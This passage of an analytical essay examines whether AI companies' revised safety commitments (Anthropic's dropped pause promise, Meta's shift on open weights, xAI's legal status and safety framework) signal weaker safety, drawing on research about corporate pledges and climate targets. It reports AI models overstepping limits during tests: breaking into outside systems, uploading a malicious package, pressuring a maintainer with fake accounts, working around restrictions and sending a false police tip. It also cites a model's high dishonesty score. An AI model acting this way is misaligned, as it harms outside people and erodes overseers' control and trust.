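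The argument rests mostly on the remaining claim, about careless developers, which depends on quantities that nobody has measured. Suppose other developers would create a 10% risk of catastrophe if Anthropic paused. If Anthropic continued, its own models would add 2 percentage points, but its research and influence would make the other developers safer. If that reduced the risk by 3 points, the total would be 9%, but if it reduced the risk by only 1 point, the total would be 11%. So continuing reduces the risk only if Anthropic's good influence outweighs the danger from its own models. Anthropic estimates both itself, and it would lose a lot of money if it concluded that it should pause.

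The estimate also changes when Anthropic is in the lead. Its models then add more danger, because nobody else has built anything as capable. Mowshowitz points out that the exception in version 2.0 applied only if another developer was reaching a threshold first, whereas Anthropic is now willing to be the first to cross one. Karnofsky replies that the leader in a race is the most credible party to propose a draw, so Anthropic would also have more influence if it were ahead. Both points seem right, but they change the estimate in opposite directions.

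### Whether Anthropic could have known in 2023

Anthropic has a fair excuse for misjudging governments, because it published the first version of its policy when hopes for regulation were near their peak, shortly before Britain's AI Safety Summit and a US executive order on AI. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, says the company misjudged what the political environment would be like by 2026.

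Anthropic had already written about competition in the policy. METR, which helped develop the idea of such policies, had also published a suggested escape clause for companies whose rivals rushed ahead, and Anthropic's 2023 exception was much narrower. A promise to pause is useful only when pausing would hurt the company, and pausing hurts an AI company mainly by letting competitors get ahead. Anthropic therefore withdrew its promise because of the kind of pressure the promise was supposed to withstand.

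Outsiders had also predicted that the promise wouldn't hold. The LessWrong post *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* contains a much earlier warning that the company's presentation of the policy was misleading, because the policy didn't strictly require a pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, says he repeatedly told Anthropic's staff that security against state-backed hackers was unachievable and that the company would change the standard before it had to meet it. Karnofsky admits he had similar doubts about security if powerful AI arrived quickly, but he thought it was still worth starting with the goal and working something out later.

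People also disagree about how firm the promise was. Karnofsky says that a voluntary pause was never a core goal, that his earlier writing discussed escape clauses, and that Anthropic is responsible for giving people a stronger impression. Habryka, in a reply to Karnofsky's post, accepts that Karnofsky was consistent, but says that other employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company in advance. As an example, he quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had called the conditions for a pause "very clear" and scolded a critic for doubting it. Hubinger answers that he was describing what the conditions were and never said that Anthropic couldn't change them.

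That distinction would have been lost on most people reading the original exchange. Drake Thomas, another employee, concedes that many of his colleagues' statements in 2023 and 2024 presented a "much more ironclad view" of the commitments, and that this showed poor judgement. Karnofsky, though, says he has seen few specifics about who promised what to whom. (He is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and one commenter complained that readers were ignoring the financial interests of the people defending the change.)

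### How outsiders and insiders judged the change

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but came to see it more favourably. They think that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will weaken their own rules without adding anything in return. But they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. They think it could have paused and fallen behind, invoked its escape clause and argued that its models added little risk, or admitted that it wouldn't keep the promise, and they prefer the last option. They also value the Risk Reports, especially because they cover models that the company uses only internally.

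Their list leaves out some intermediate options. Anthropic could have kept a promise to pause for a fixed period, such as three months, which would have limited the damage if rivals carried on. Williams and Freund themselves suggest other commitments that it could have made alone with little sacrifice, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain level.

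Mowshowitz agrees that announcing the change was more honest than breaking the promise quietly later, but argues that Anthropic still broke it and should lose trust as a result. People had taken jobs at the company, or stopped criticising it, partly because of the policy. He now treats everything in the new version as a statement of intent. Habryka, who holds a similar view, thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it but should never have published it.

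Chris Painter of METR told TIME that Anthropic had moved into "triage mode" because methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with AI's abilities. He liked Anthropic's new reporting but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually without ever setting off an alarm.

Anthropic and Karnofsky give somewhat different reasons for the rewrite. The company's post mainly describes adapting to slow governments and unclear tests. Karnofsky mainly describes correcting a mistake, since he thinks unilateral promises to pause were never a good idea and doesn't believe that any leading company would keep one for long. His account fits the timing better. The old policy apparently did change what Anthropic did when a goal was achievable, although the company changed the policy when the goal wasn't. Karnofsky credits it with making Anthropic's models much harder to trick into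 helping with chemical and biological weapons, which took work from many parts of the company. Habryka doubts that this protection would delay a determined attacker for long.

### What Anthropic did without the promise

Less than two months after dropping the promise, Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking abilities. No threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy covered hacking. Older versions had listed it only as something to assess, and version 3.0 removed even that. Anthropic therefore made one of its most cautious decisions of the year when its own rules did not require it. This supports Karnofsky's view that a policy's wording matters less than having people who take safety seriously. But the delay was fairly short. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker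 model.

Anthropic has also kept up the new reporting. Its *Risk Report* (2026), from August, spends more than 70 pages on the danger of misaligned models alone and discusses models that the company hadn't released. In October the company met a goal from its roadmap almost three months early. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding ways around the safeguards against biological weapons. The company compared this system with the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to do the same work. Anthropic set the goal and judged the result itself, but it had expressed only "moderate confidence" of success beforehand, so the goal wasn't trivially easy.

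Anthropic's record on testing was much worse. Between 30 July and 9 September it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

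The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, had a similar experience in July. In its test, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the person maintaining it. When the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person, the model attacked just as often.

On 9 October Anthropic reported more unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune reported that one model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact as minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

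The old promise probably wouldn't have prevented these incidents, which were failures to isolate tests and to notice what models were doing. It required a pause if a model crossed a capability threshold before the matching safeguards were ready. The incidents show that Anthropic was less careful than its reputation suggested, but there is little reason to think it was more careful before February. The suspension counts in its favour, since it makes realistic testing harder. But it came more than two months after the first disclosure, and OpenAI took comparable steps after its own incident, so it is weak evidence of how Anthropic's priorities compare with other companies'.

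### "Not a safe AI company"

On 18 November a group of scientists and other public figures released a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signers accused Anthropic of warning against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's February decision to drop its unilateral commitments, according to The Next Web. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark signed the statement, and the organisers counted more than 1,000 names within a week. Tegmark chairs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that condemned Anthropic for racing to build self-improving AI, according to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). The article also cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had activated part of its Responsible Scaling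 Policy shortly before its planned stock-market listing.

The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to develop faster, so they can't all have meant the same thing by "safe". The signatures also aren't independent pieces of evidence, since everyone was responding to the same public record. The charge about racing is more serious, because it challenges Anthropic's main reason for dropping the pause. If Anthropic is now setting the pace, it can't easily defend its speed by arguing that careless developers might otherwise set the pace.

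The closest thing to a public reply seems to be *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), an essay that Anthropic's chief executive published on 30 November. Amodei argues that the size of the risk depends on choices such as whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold [a model] back when something looks wrong". He opposes a general pause but proposes laws that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Developers might also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

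These proposals fit the reasoning behind version 3.0. If no company can safely slow down alone, they all need a shared rule, and Williams and Freund had complained in the spring that Anthropic wasn't pushing for one as hard as its own reasoning implied it should. By October the company had also promised a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, dismissed Amodei's plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competition. That is a fair worry about the outside testing and the paperwork, but it applies less well to the waiting period, which would hold back the leading companies the most.

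The response to Amodei's earlier call for a slowdown, in September, also weakens one of the premises of the February rewrite. Karnofsky had argued that some companies would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity. Some still might, but Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk, who run the best-known competitors, all publicly backed the call. Their support may be only talk. Even so, Anthropic had a promise it could have offered as its side of a deal, and gave it up about six months before the others showed interest in one.

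Anthropic has since started to hold back anyway. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that, besides delaying the training of its next model and adopting a 14-day wait, the company has paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures can keep up. The 2023 policy would have required roughly the same thing if safeguards had fallen behind, but Anthropic can now end the pause whenever it likes. Mowshowitz promised in the spring to admit publicly that he had been wrong about Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at a significant cost. It is too early to say that this pause meets his conditions. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5.2, then the highest-scoring model on one broad index of AI capabilities, only three weeks before the announcement, so it has lost little by pausing so far.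 The pause will be much better evidence of its commitment to safety if it continues after a competitor releases a stronger model.

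## Meta's retreat from open release and xAI's change of legal status

Anthropic's promise to pause was plainly about safety, even though it did little to bind the company. Meta's best-known principle, its promise of openness, is harder to classify because people who worry about dangerous AI disagree about whether openness makes AI safer.

In January 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said the company wanted to build general intelligence and "open source it responsibly". That July he called open source "necessary for a positive AI future". *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’* (Nolan, 2025) compares that statement with his later position. Meta was then publishing the weights of its Llama models, the numbers a model learns in training, so that anyone could download, run and alter the models.

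Zuckerberg was more guarded in *Personal Superintelligence*, his letter of 30 July 2025. He wrote that superintelligence would raise "novel safety concerns" and that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open source". He covered this in two sentences and named no capability that would lead Meta to keep a model closed.

The change was smaller than it looked. The word "responsibly" had always left Meta room to withhold a model, and Zuckerberg had said in an April 2024 interview that Meta wouldn't open one if that became irresponsible. The July letter also added no rule to the more precise one already in Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists. In that framework, Meta committed not to release a model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyber, chemical or biological attack.

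### What Meta kept closed and what it opened

Llama had a middling reception from users and in independent rankings, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Meta hired a new research team, and in April 2026 it released the team's first model, Muse Spark, without publishing the weights. Zuckerberg promised that the Muse family would also include open models.

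Meta released Muse Glimmer on 10 August. The model is small enough to run on a laptop, and users can download and alter it, though The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision* notes that they don't get everything that went into making it. Meta also promised to release the weights of a version of its more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026).

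On the same day, Zuckerberg published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, rejecting the idea that AI is so dangerous that only an extreme concentration of power can make it safe. In 2025 he had mentioned safety as a reason to hold some models back, but in this essay he mainly presented openness as protection against a few companies or governments controlling the technology.

### Caution or commerce

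Giving up open release can be cautious. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't recall it or see what they do with it, and they can train away its refusals. But outsiders can also study an open model and use it for defence. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (2026) quotes Matt Lane of the digital rights group Fight for the Future, who thinks shared access matters when AI can be used to hack voting and benefits systems. So Meta's move away from open release doesn't by itself show whether its concern for safety rose or fell.

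It can also be a commercial move. Safety and commercial motives often lead to the same decision, because a company's most capable model tends to be both its most dangerous and its most valuable. They lead to different decisions in the two middle rows of this table.

| The model | A cautious company | A company protecting its sales |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous and valuable | Keeps it closed | Keeps it closed |
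| Safe enough to open, and valuable | Can open it | Keeps it closed |
| Dangerous, with little sales value | Keeps it closed | Can open it |
| Safe enough to open, with little sales value | Can open it | Can open it |

Muse Glimmer probably belongs in the bottom row, so its release is uninformative, but Muse Spark is more useful evidence. If Meta could safely open a version of Spark 1.2 in August, it is unlikely to have kept the original Spark closed in April because of danger, since the later model is presumably at least as capable. However, Meta might have learned something reassuring in those four months, or might have planned to remove risky abilities from the open version. Meta could resolve the question by publishing test results that showed which dangerous ability kept Spark closed and what had changed by August.

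The commercial explanation needs fewer assumptions. In 2024 Zuckerberg pointed out that Meta didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little. The Nightly describes how Meta then turned to proprietary models it could charge for. *Life After Llama* adds that Meta was previewing Spark for outside developers and preparing to compete for business customers.

Meta may have had both motives, but a company that wants to keep its model closed anyway gives up little by being cautious. The 2025 letter would be better evidence of concern for safety if Meta had held back a model it stood to gain from releasing openly.

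By August 2026 Meta had more to gain from openness because it was struggling to keep up with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Zuckerberg criticised American restrictions for benefiting foreign labs. He also defended distillation, the training of a model on a stronger model's outputs, which mostly helps developers who are behind. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the letter and none of "advertising", the business that pays for Meta's AI. Lane agreed with Zuckerberg about open source but said that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's systems.

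Meta's position on openness has followed its commercial interests, both toward open release and away from it, so it is a poor guide to how much the company cares about safety. This doesn't make the argument about concentrated power wrong.

Meta's safety rules also changed. Fortune (2026) reports that Meta evaluated Muse Spark under an updated framework before releasing it. In August Zuckerberg said that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releasing models and to review whether releases met them. Most companies leave such decisions to executives, so this could be an improvement. But those powers don't necessarily include stopping a release, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of Meta's shareholder votes.

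Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, noted that AI models, including Meta's, had recently hacked other companies, and asked why Meta thought anyone could control something far more capable. His objection applies equally to closed and open models. How well Meta contains its models during testing is better evidence about its safety priorities than whether it later publishes their weights.

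### xAI's short life as a benefit corporation

xAI has also opened an older model while keeping newer ones closed. It published the weights of its first Grok model in March 2024, but Musk's cross-examination in the OpenAI trial established that it hadn't opened its most current ones, Piedmont Exedra reported. Critics have paid more attention to a change in xAI's legal status.

Musk founded xAI in Nevada on 9 March 2023, the date of its articles of incorporation in SilverFlume's *Filing History* (2023), a record from the state's business portal. That December, Peterson reported in *Musk’s xAI Incorporates as Benefit Corporation With ‘Positive Impact’ Goal* that xAI had organised itself as a benefit corporation, which in Nevada is a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. xAI's stated purpose was to have a "material positive impact on society and the environment", with no mention of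 AI or safety.

By May 2024 xAI had dropped the status. It doesn't seem to have announced this, and a year later Fortune (2025) still listed xAI among the AI companies that had chosen the structure. The change became widely known only in August 2025, when reporters found it in Nevada's records.

When xAI stopped being a benefit corporation, it no longer had a duty to consider its public purpose. Nevada law had also required it to have an outsider assess its social impact every year and to publish a report, according to The Decoder's *xAI follows OpenAI and Anthropic with benefit corporation structure*. xAI was a benefit corporation for about fourteen months at most, so it was probably required to publish no more than one report. According to Gizmodo's *Elon Musk's xAI jumps on the bandwagon of rich startups benefiting humanity*, only a director or a large shareholder could have sued the company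 for neglecting its purpose.

Even so, companies don't usually remove a legal duty unless they see some drawback to it. xAI announced a $6 billion funding round in the same month, and its investors or their lawyers may have wanted a simpler structure. Musk had sued OpenAI a few months earlier, alleging that it had abandoned its mission in pursuit of profit. OpenAI later had to negotiate its restructuring with two attorneys general, but xAI could change its status without doing so because it had never been a charity.

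### The safety framework that came later

xAI published no safety framework while it was a benefit corporation. Its first attempt, a draft from xAI (2025), appeared nine months after it had given up the status. The table compares this draft with the versions that xAI (2025) published in August and xAI (2026) published the following June.

| Subject | February 2025 draft | August 2025 | June 2026 |
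|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | Models such as Grok | Frontier models such as Grok |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Sample figures, with the real limits still to come | Answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions | No figure |
| Dishonesty | A sample limit of 50% | Lie in fewer than half of cases on a test called MASK | No figure |
| Hacking | Sample figures for two tests | Rely on the model's basic refusals | Special tests, refusal training, filters and monitoring |
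| Possible thieves of the model | Criminals and other non-state attackers | The same | Insiders and state-backed attackers too |
| A running system that makes a catastrophe much more likely | xAI "would" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down | xAI "may" shut it down |

The draft did not apply to any existing model, and xAI replaced it three months later than it had promised. The August version was the first with real limits, but they were very loose. A model that answered 4% of restricted questions would pass, so someone who asked 50 would get two answers on average. MASK compares what a model says when asked neutrally with what it says under pressure to lie. A model that lied 49% of the time would also pass. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* calls it "crazy" to treat such a score as proof that the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable.

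xAI then exceeded even this limit. About a week after publishing the framework, it announced Grok Code Fast 1, a model for programmers with a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, as *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* records. xAI argued that the model was less capable than Grok 4 and that few people would use it as a general assistant. That may be a fair account of the risk, but xAI didn't directly acknowledge that it had missed its own standard. Few of the cases at other companies are this clear, because few companies have published a number that a released model could fail.

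In December 2025, two days before California's law on safety frameworks took effect, xAI (2025) kept both limits in its framework and declared that the framework complied with the law. The version published six months later, in June, removed both. California's Attorney General could now enforce published limits, which gave xAI a reason to remove them, though it had known about the law when it kept them in December. The June version also follows the EU's code of practice closely, so xAI's lawyers may simply have started again from the European template.

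The June version is stronger in other ways. xAI now promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, requires evaluation before public release, and covers harmful manipulation. It says it will proceed only if it judges the risks "acceptable", but it no longer publishes a figure that would let outsiders check that judgement. Like Google's February 2025 framework, the June version covers more dangers but makes some of its promises harder to test.

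Outside testing has improved a little. In May 2026 xAI signed a voluntary agreement to let the US Commerce Department test its models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #73*. OpenAI and Anthropic were already part of that programme.

### Grok's harmful outputs

xAI's public record looks much worse after it dropped the benefit status than before. In July 2025 Grok praised Adolf Hitler on the social network X, four days after Musk announced improvements meant to fix answers he considered too liberal. From December, users got it to make sexualised images of real women and children. In January 2026 X restricted image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers, but the feature stayed free in Grok's own app and on its website.

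The comparison isn't a fair test of the legal change, because Grok itself changed. Until May 2024 it was available only to paying subscribers and couldn't generate images. It later reached far more people and could do more harm. xAI's response in January 2026 is still hard to defend, because it left the same tool available for free elsewhere.

The framework concentrated on weapons and loss of control and didn't address either scandal directly. xAI described Grok's presence on X as a safety measure because the company could watch public conversations and respond quickly. It first made this claim in August 2025, six weeks after the Hitler posts, and repeated it in December. This kind of monitoring can reveal a problem only after people have seen the output.

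The images eventually became a financial risk. Satter, Wang and Dastin reported that SpaceX, in its filing for a stock-market listing, warned of inquiries into the images that could lead to "loss of access to certain markets, which has occurred in the past". MLex's *SpaceX unit xAI faces intense regulatory scrutiny, says initial US S-1 filing* (2026) adds that SpaceX also listed AI laws in the EU, California and New York as risks. Regulators could threaten xAI's revenue, but nobody seems to have used the company's old public purpose to do that.

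### What the legal purpose had constrained

SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, bought xAI in February 2026 and listed its own shares in June. It now calls xAI SpaceX Super Intelligence. SpaceX told investors in its *S-1/A* that Musk would keep a majority of the votes after the listing and that it would use exemptions from some of the stock exchange's governance rules. More than a billion of Musk's shares depend on targets that do not concern AI safety. The targets combine SpaceX's market value with either a Mars colony of a million people or enormous data centres in space.

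Outside shareholders can still complain, but they have other concerns. Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* describes a letter from SOC Investment Group about staff departures at xAI and whether SpaceX should have considered writing down xAI's assets.

The prospectus also describes SpaceX and xAI as having been under common control before the merger, so in practice a director or large investor would have had to challenge Musk to enforce xAI's public purpose. Few would have wanted to, and the purpose was so broad that Musk could have defended almost any decision as good for society. The purpose probably didn't constrain anything xAI did in 2023 or 2024.

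The legal status might have mattered later, since it would have given a large investor alarmed by the images of children grounds to sue. By dropping it, xAI gave up a small chance of outside discipline before anyone knew how useful that might be. This is slight evidence of a weaker commitment, and the silence adds a little to it. But the change is better read as a correction, because there is no sign that the purpose ever guided the company.

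Musk's testimony in April 2026 also supports this. OpenAI's lawyer, William Savitt, suggested that Musk's safety concerns seemed to sharpen "whenever someone else had the wheel", in the words of Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026). Musk agreed that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk" and that xAI has this risk too, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. A benefit corporation is also a for-profit company, so by Musk's account xAI has had this risk since he founded it.

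## What research shows about stated values and later conduct

Five AI companies are too few to show how often a company that rewrites its promises later behaves differently. Researchers have studied stated values at far more ordinary businesses, and since 2023 some have scored AI companies against their own pledges. Most of this research is about whether companies live up to their statements, or whether enforcement helps. The dispute about AI companies is more about what it means when a company withdraws a statement, and the most useful evidence on that comes from corporate climate targets.

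### Advertised values

In *The value of corporate culture*, Guiso, Sapienza and Zingales (2015) studied the values that large American companies advertise. They report in a summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *The Value of Corporate Culture* (2014), that 85% of S&P 500 companies had a web page or section about their culture. Innovation was the most common value, claimed by 80%, followed by integrity and respect at 70%. None of this correlated significantly with the companies' performance.

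Guiso and colleagues then examined surveys of employees at more than 1,000 US companies. Companies performed better where employees thought top managers were trustworthy and ethical. In an earlier draft, they also reported that advertised values were uncorrelated with the values that employees, and even managers, actually shared.

The draft's finding is more relevant here because even an honest company can lose money, which makes financial performance a poor measure of ethical conduct. It's also hard to predict anything from an advertised value when most companies advertise the same ones. Still, the results fit the example of OpenAI's careers page, where the switch to "AGI focus" gave almost no indication of how the company would treat its safety researchers. They also suggest that the opinions of staff, such as Leike's reasons for resigning, deserve more weight than a list of values.

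Guiso and colleagues also found that publicly traded companies were less able than private ones to sustain integrity as a value. This is a reason for some concern because OpenAI and Anthropic are both preparing to list their shares, although companies that go public also differ in many other ways.

A closer comparison is the 2019 statement in which the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives of large American companies, revised its stated purpose of a corporation. *CEOs' Endorsements of Stakeholder Values* (Dammann and Lawrence, 2024) reports that 181 of the executives endorsed the idea that companies should serve everyone they affect, not only their shareholders. Some people saw a real change in American business, and others called the statement empty talk.

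Bebchuk and Tallarita (2022), in *Will Corporations Deliver Value to All Stakeholders?*, tested the statement against the signatories' other documents. According to Fortune (2021), they reasoned that a company with a new purpose would have to write it into its governance guidelines, bylaws and rules for paying directors. They examined such documents at 136 public companies and concluded that the statement was "mostly for show". In their view, these companies had neither intended nor expected to treat workers, customers or suppliers differently. Raghunandan and Rajgopal (2023), in *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, likewise found no evidence that signatories behaved as they had proclaimed.

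Bebchuk and Tallarita had criticised the statement before, and they compared only documents, so their method would miss a company that started treating its workers better without changing its bylaws. But both studies suggest that adopting a broad statement of purpose usually changes little at a company. If so, removing one may also change little. That is a reason to worry less about OpenAI's edit to its tax form, though these signatories were adding a purpose and OpenAI was removing words from an existing one.

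### Pledges to the White House and in Seoul

Promises to governments are more specific than a claim of integrity. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* split the eight commitments of 2023 into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all sixteen signatories. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%, while Anthropic scored 80% and Google 77%. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores before the team settled the rest.

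The scores were based only on what the companies had published by the end of 2024, so they partly measure how much a company discloses. OpenAI scored highest, though it had disbanded its Superalignment team that year. One of the five indicators it failed was about empowering its trust and safety teams, so the scores reflected a related weakness, but only as one point out of 30.

Some of the other points were easy to earn. The average for watermarking and similar ways of tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because half of the companies made no audio or image models and passed automatically. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with child safety organisations, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Companies did worst on protecting their models from theft. The paper gives that average as 17% in one place and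 23% in another, depending on whether Palantir scored zero or full marks.

The scores also can't show whether the pledge changed anything, since there is no comparison with companies that didn't sign or with the signatories' earlier behaviour. The first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, compared with 45% for the eight that joined two months later. The early signatories may have cared more, but companies that already did most of these things would also have found it easier to sign quickly.

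At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, AI companies made a second set of promises, and twenty eventually signed. They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would stay below them. According to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025), eight of the twenty had not published one. Stelling and colleagues name six of these companies: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Zhipu AI and the Technology Innovation Institute. (IBM and Samsung also signed, and appear neither among those six nor among the twelve companies whose frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored.)

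The 60% of signatories that published a framework kept the easiest promise they made in Seoul. The hardest was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds. Anthropic, one of the signatories, has since removed a similar promise from its own policy. Counting published frameworks doesn't test whether companies will keep that hardest promise, because a company can count as having kept its word with a framework that says only that it "may consider" stopping.

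### Rules that somebody enforces

Many companies also have codes of conduct for their staff. Studies disagree about whether simply having a code prevents misconduct, but there is better evidence that enforcing one does. *Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels*, a meta-analysis by Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, pools the results of more than 30 years of research into why people make unethical decisions at work, and treats the organisation as one of the causes.

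A later study, *Good apples in good barrels*, interprets the pooled evidence as suggesting that strong enforcement of a code reduces unethical behaviour, but notes that this conclusion is based on a limited number of studies. It also reports that conscientious people respond more to enforcement than others do. If that holds at AI companies, losing safety staff could make a company's rules less effective even if their wording stays the same.

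Research on ethics codes applies imperfectly to safety frameworks. Managers enforce a code of conduct on their employees, whereas a safety framework is supposed to restrain managers such as OpenAI's chief executive, who makes the final decision under it. The research is more relevant where somebody outside management can act, such as California's Attorney General or the safety committee of OpenAI's nonprofit. It gives some reason to think that the committee's power to halt a release matters more than the wording of the mission, provided the committee uses it.

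### Targets that disappeared

In 2017 the airline Finnair announced that by 2020 it would cut its carbon intensity by about 17% from the 2013 level. In 2020, its financial statements didn't mention the target. Finnair had set two new ones, to roughly halve its emissions by 2025 and to reach net zero by 2045, as Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) recounts.

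Companies often stop reporting on a public target without disclosing whether they met it. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It used the companies' reports to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a company's emissions. Of these companies, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) never disclosed the outcome, and their targets disappeared from the reports.

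Some of those companies had replaced the old target with a more ambitious one, which would be adaptation. Others seem to have dropped a target they expected to miss. For companies with absolute targets, Jiang and colleagues could work out the result from reported emissions, and 63% of those companies would have missed their targets. The next table is calculated as if the same share applied to all 320 companies.

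| | Company reported the outcome | Target disappeared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target met | 633 | about 118 | about 751 |
| Target missed | 88 | about 202 | about 290 |

On these figures, companies dropped about 70% of the targets they were going to miss and 16% of the targets they were going to meet. The likelihood ratio is

$$\frac{202/290}{118/751} \approx 4.4.$$

If a reader starts at even odds that a company will miss its target, learning that the target has disappeared should raise their estimate to about 81%. The likelihood ratio behind this update comes mainly from data, unlike most of the ratios one can attach to AI companies' revisions. It is a reasonable starting point when a company quietly drops a specific promise with a deadline, but far too high for a vague phrase such as "safely benefits humanity", which no company can measurably miss.

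Critics usually want to show more than a dropped or loosened commitment supports. Companies whose emissions targets disappeared had fallen behind schedule more often in earlier years, but their overall cuts in emissions were not significantly different from those of companies that met their targets. The disappearance of a target was a good sign that a company would break its promise, but gave little reason to think it was doing less about emissions than others. Similarly, Anthropic's decision to loosen its security standard just before it had to meet it is good evidence that it would have struggled to meet the old one, but much weaker evidence that it protects its models less well than its competitors do.

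The emissions figures show no general collapse in effort, and they include some time after most of the targets had gone, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020. Comparing each company before and after it dropped its target would better test whether companies try less hard afterward.

### Who pays for a broken promise

The companies in the climate study faced almost no consequences for missing their targets. Announcing a target had improved their press coverage and environmental ratings, but missing it had no significant effect on either, or on their share prices. Only three of the 88 companies that missed their targets got any press coverage for it, and all three had admitted the failure in their own reports. Jiang and colleagues found no coverage of the targets that disappeared.

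Shares in two of the three companies, FedEx and Kraft Heinz, did about 4% and 6% worse than expected in the days around the articles. Two cases are too few to prove anything, but Jiang and colleagues worry that people may punish companies that are open about a failure more than those that hide it. Something similar may have happened with AI. Anthropic explained at length why it ended its promise to pause and was heavily criticized. Google dropped its testing schedule without mentioning it in the announcement, and few people seem to have noticed.

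Of 78 sustainability reports from companies that had missed their climate targets, only 26 acknowledged it. The AI developers in Zhu's study were about as candid when they weakened their safety frameworks.

In countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, 34% of the targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a company under pressure to succeed may find it less damaging to drop a target than to miss it. California's law on safety frameworks creates a similar incentive, so now that it is in force we should expect AI companies to delete more from their frameworks, even if they are as careful as before. Each deletion is therefore somewhat weaker evidence of a weaker commitment to safety. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies whose emissions got more media attention.

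### Changes in safety frameworks over time

Researchers have begun to track AI companies' revisions, but they have mostly compared texts. Zhu compared successive versions of safety frameworks, and Stelling and colleagues rescored xAI's and Google DeepMind's frameworks after each company published a new version. Neither study measured what companies did after a revision.

Stelling and colleagues record one case that resembles the disappearance of a climate target. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4, which scored above the sample limits for hacking in the company's draft framework. In August it published a final framework without those limits. The draft covered only future models, so xAI hadn't strictly broken a rule. But anyone who suspected, from the removal of the limits alone, that a model had exceeded them would have been right. xAI had also promised to share such test results, but it released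 Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them.

### Applying these findings to AI companies

A climate target has a number and a date, and companies often keep reporting their emissions after dropping the target. Promises about AI are mostly conditional. Anthropic's promise to pause would have applied only if a model had become too capable for its safeguards, so nobody can now determine whether the company would have kept it. Most of the commitments AI companies have dropped therefore have no equivalent of the 63% figure for climate targets.

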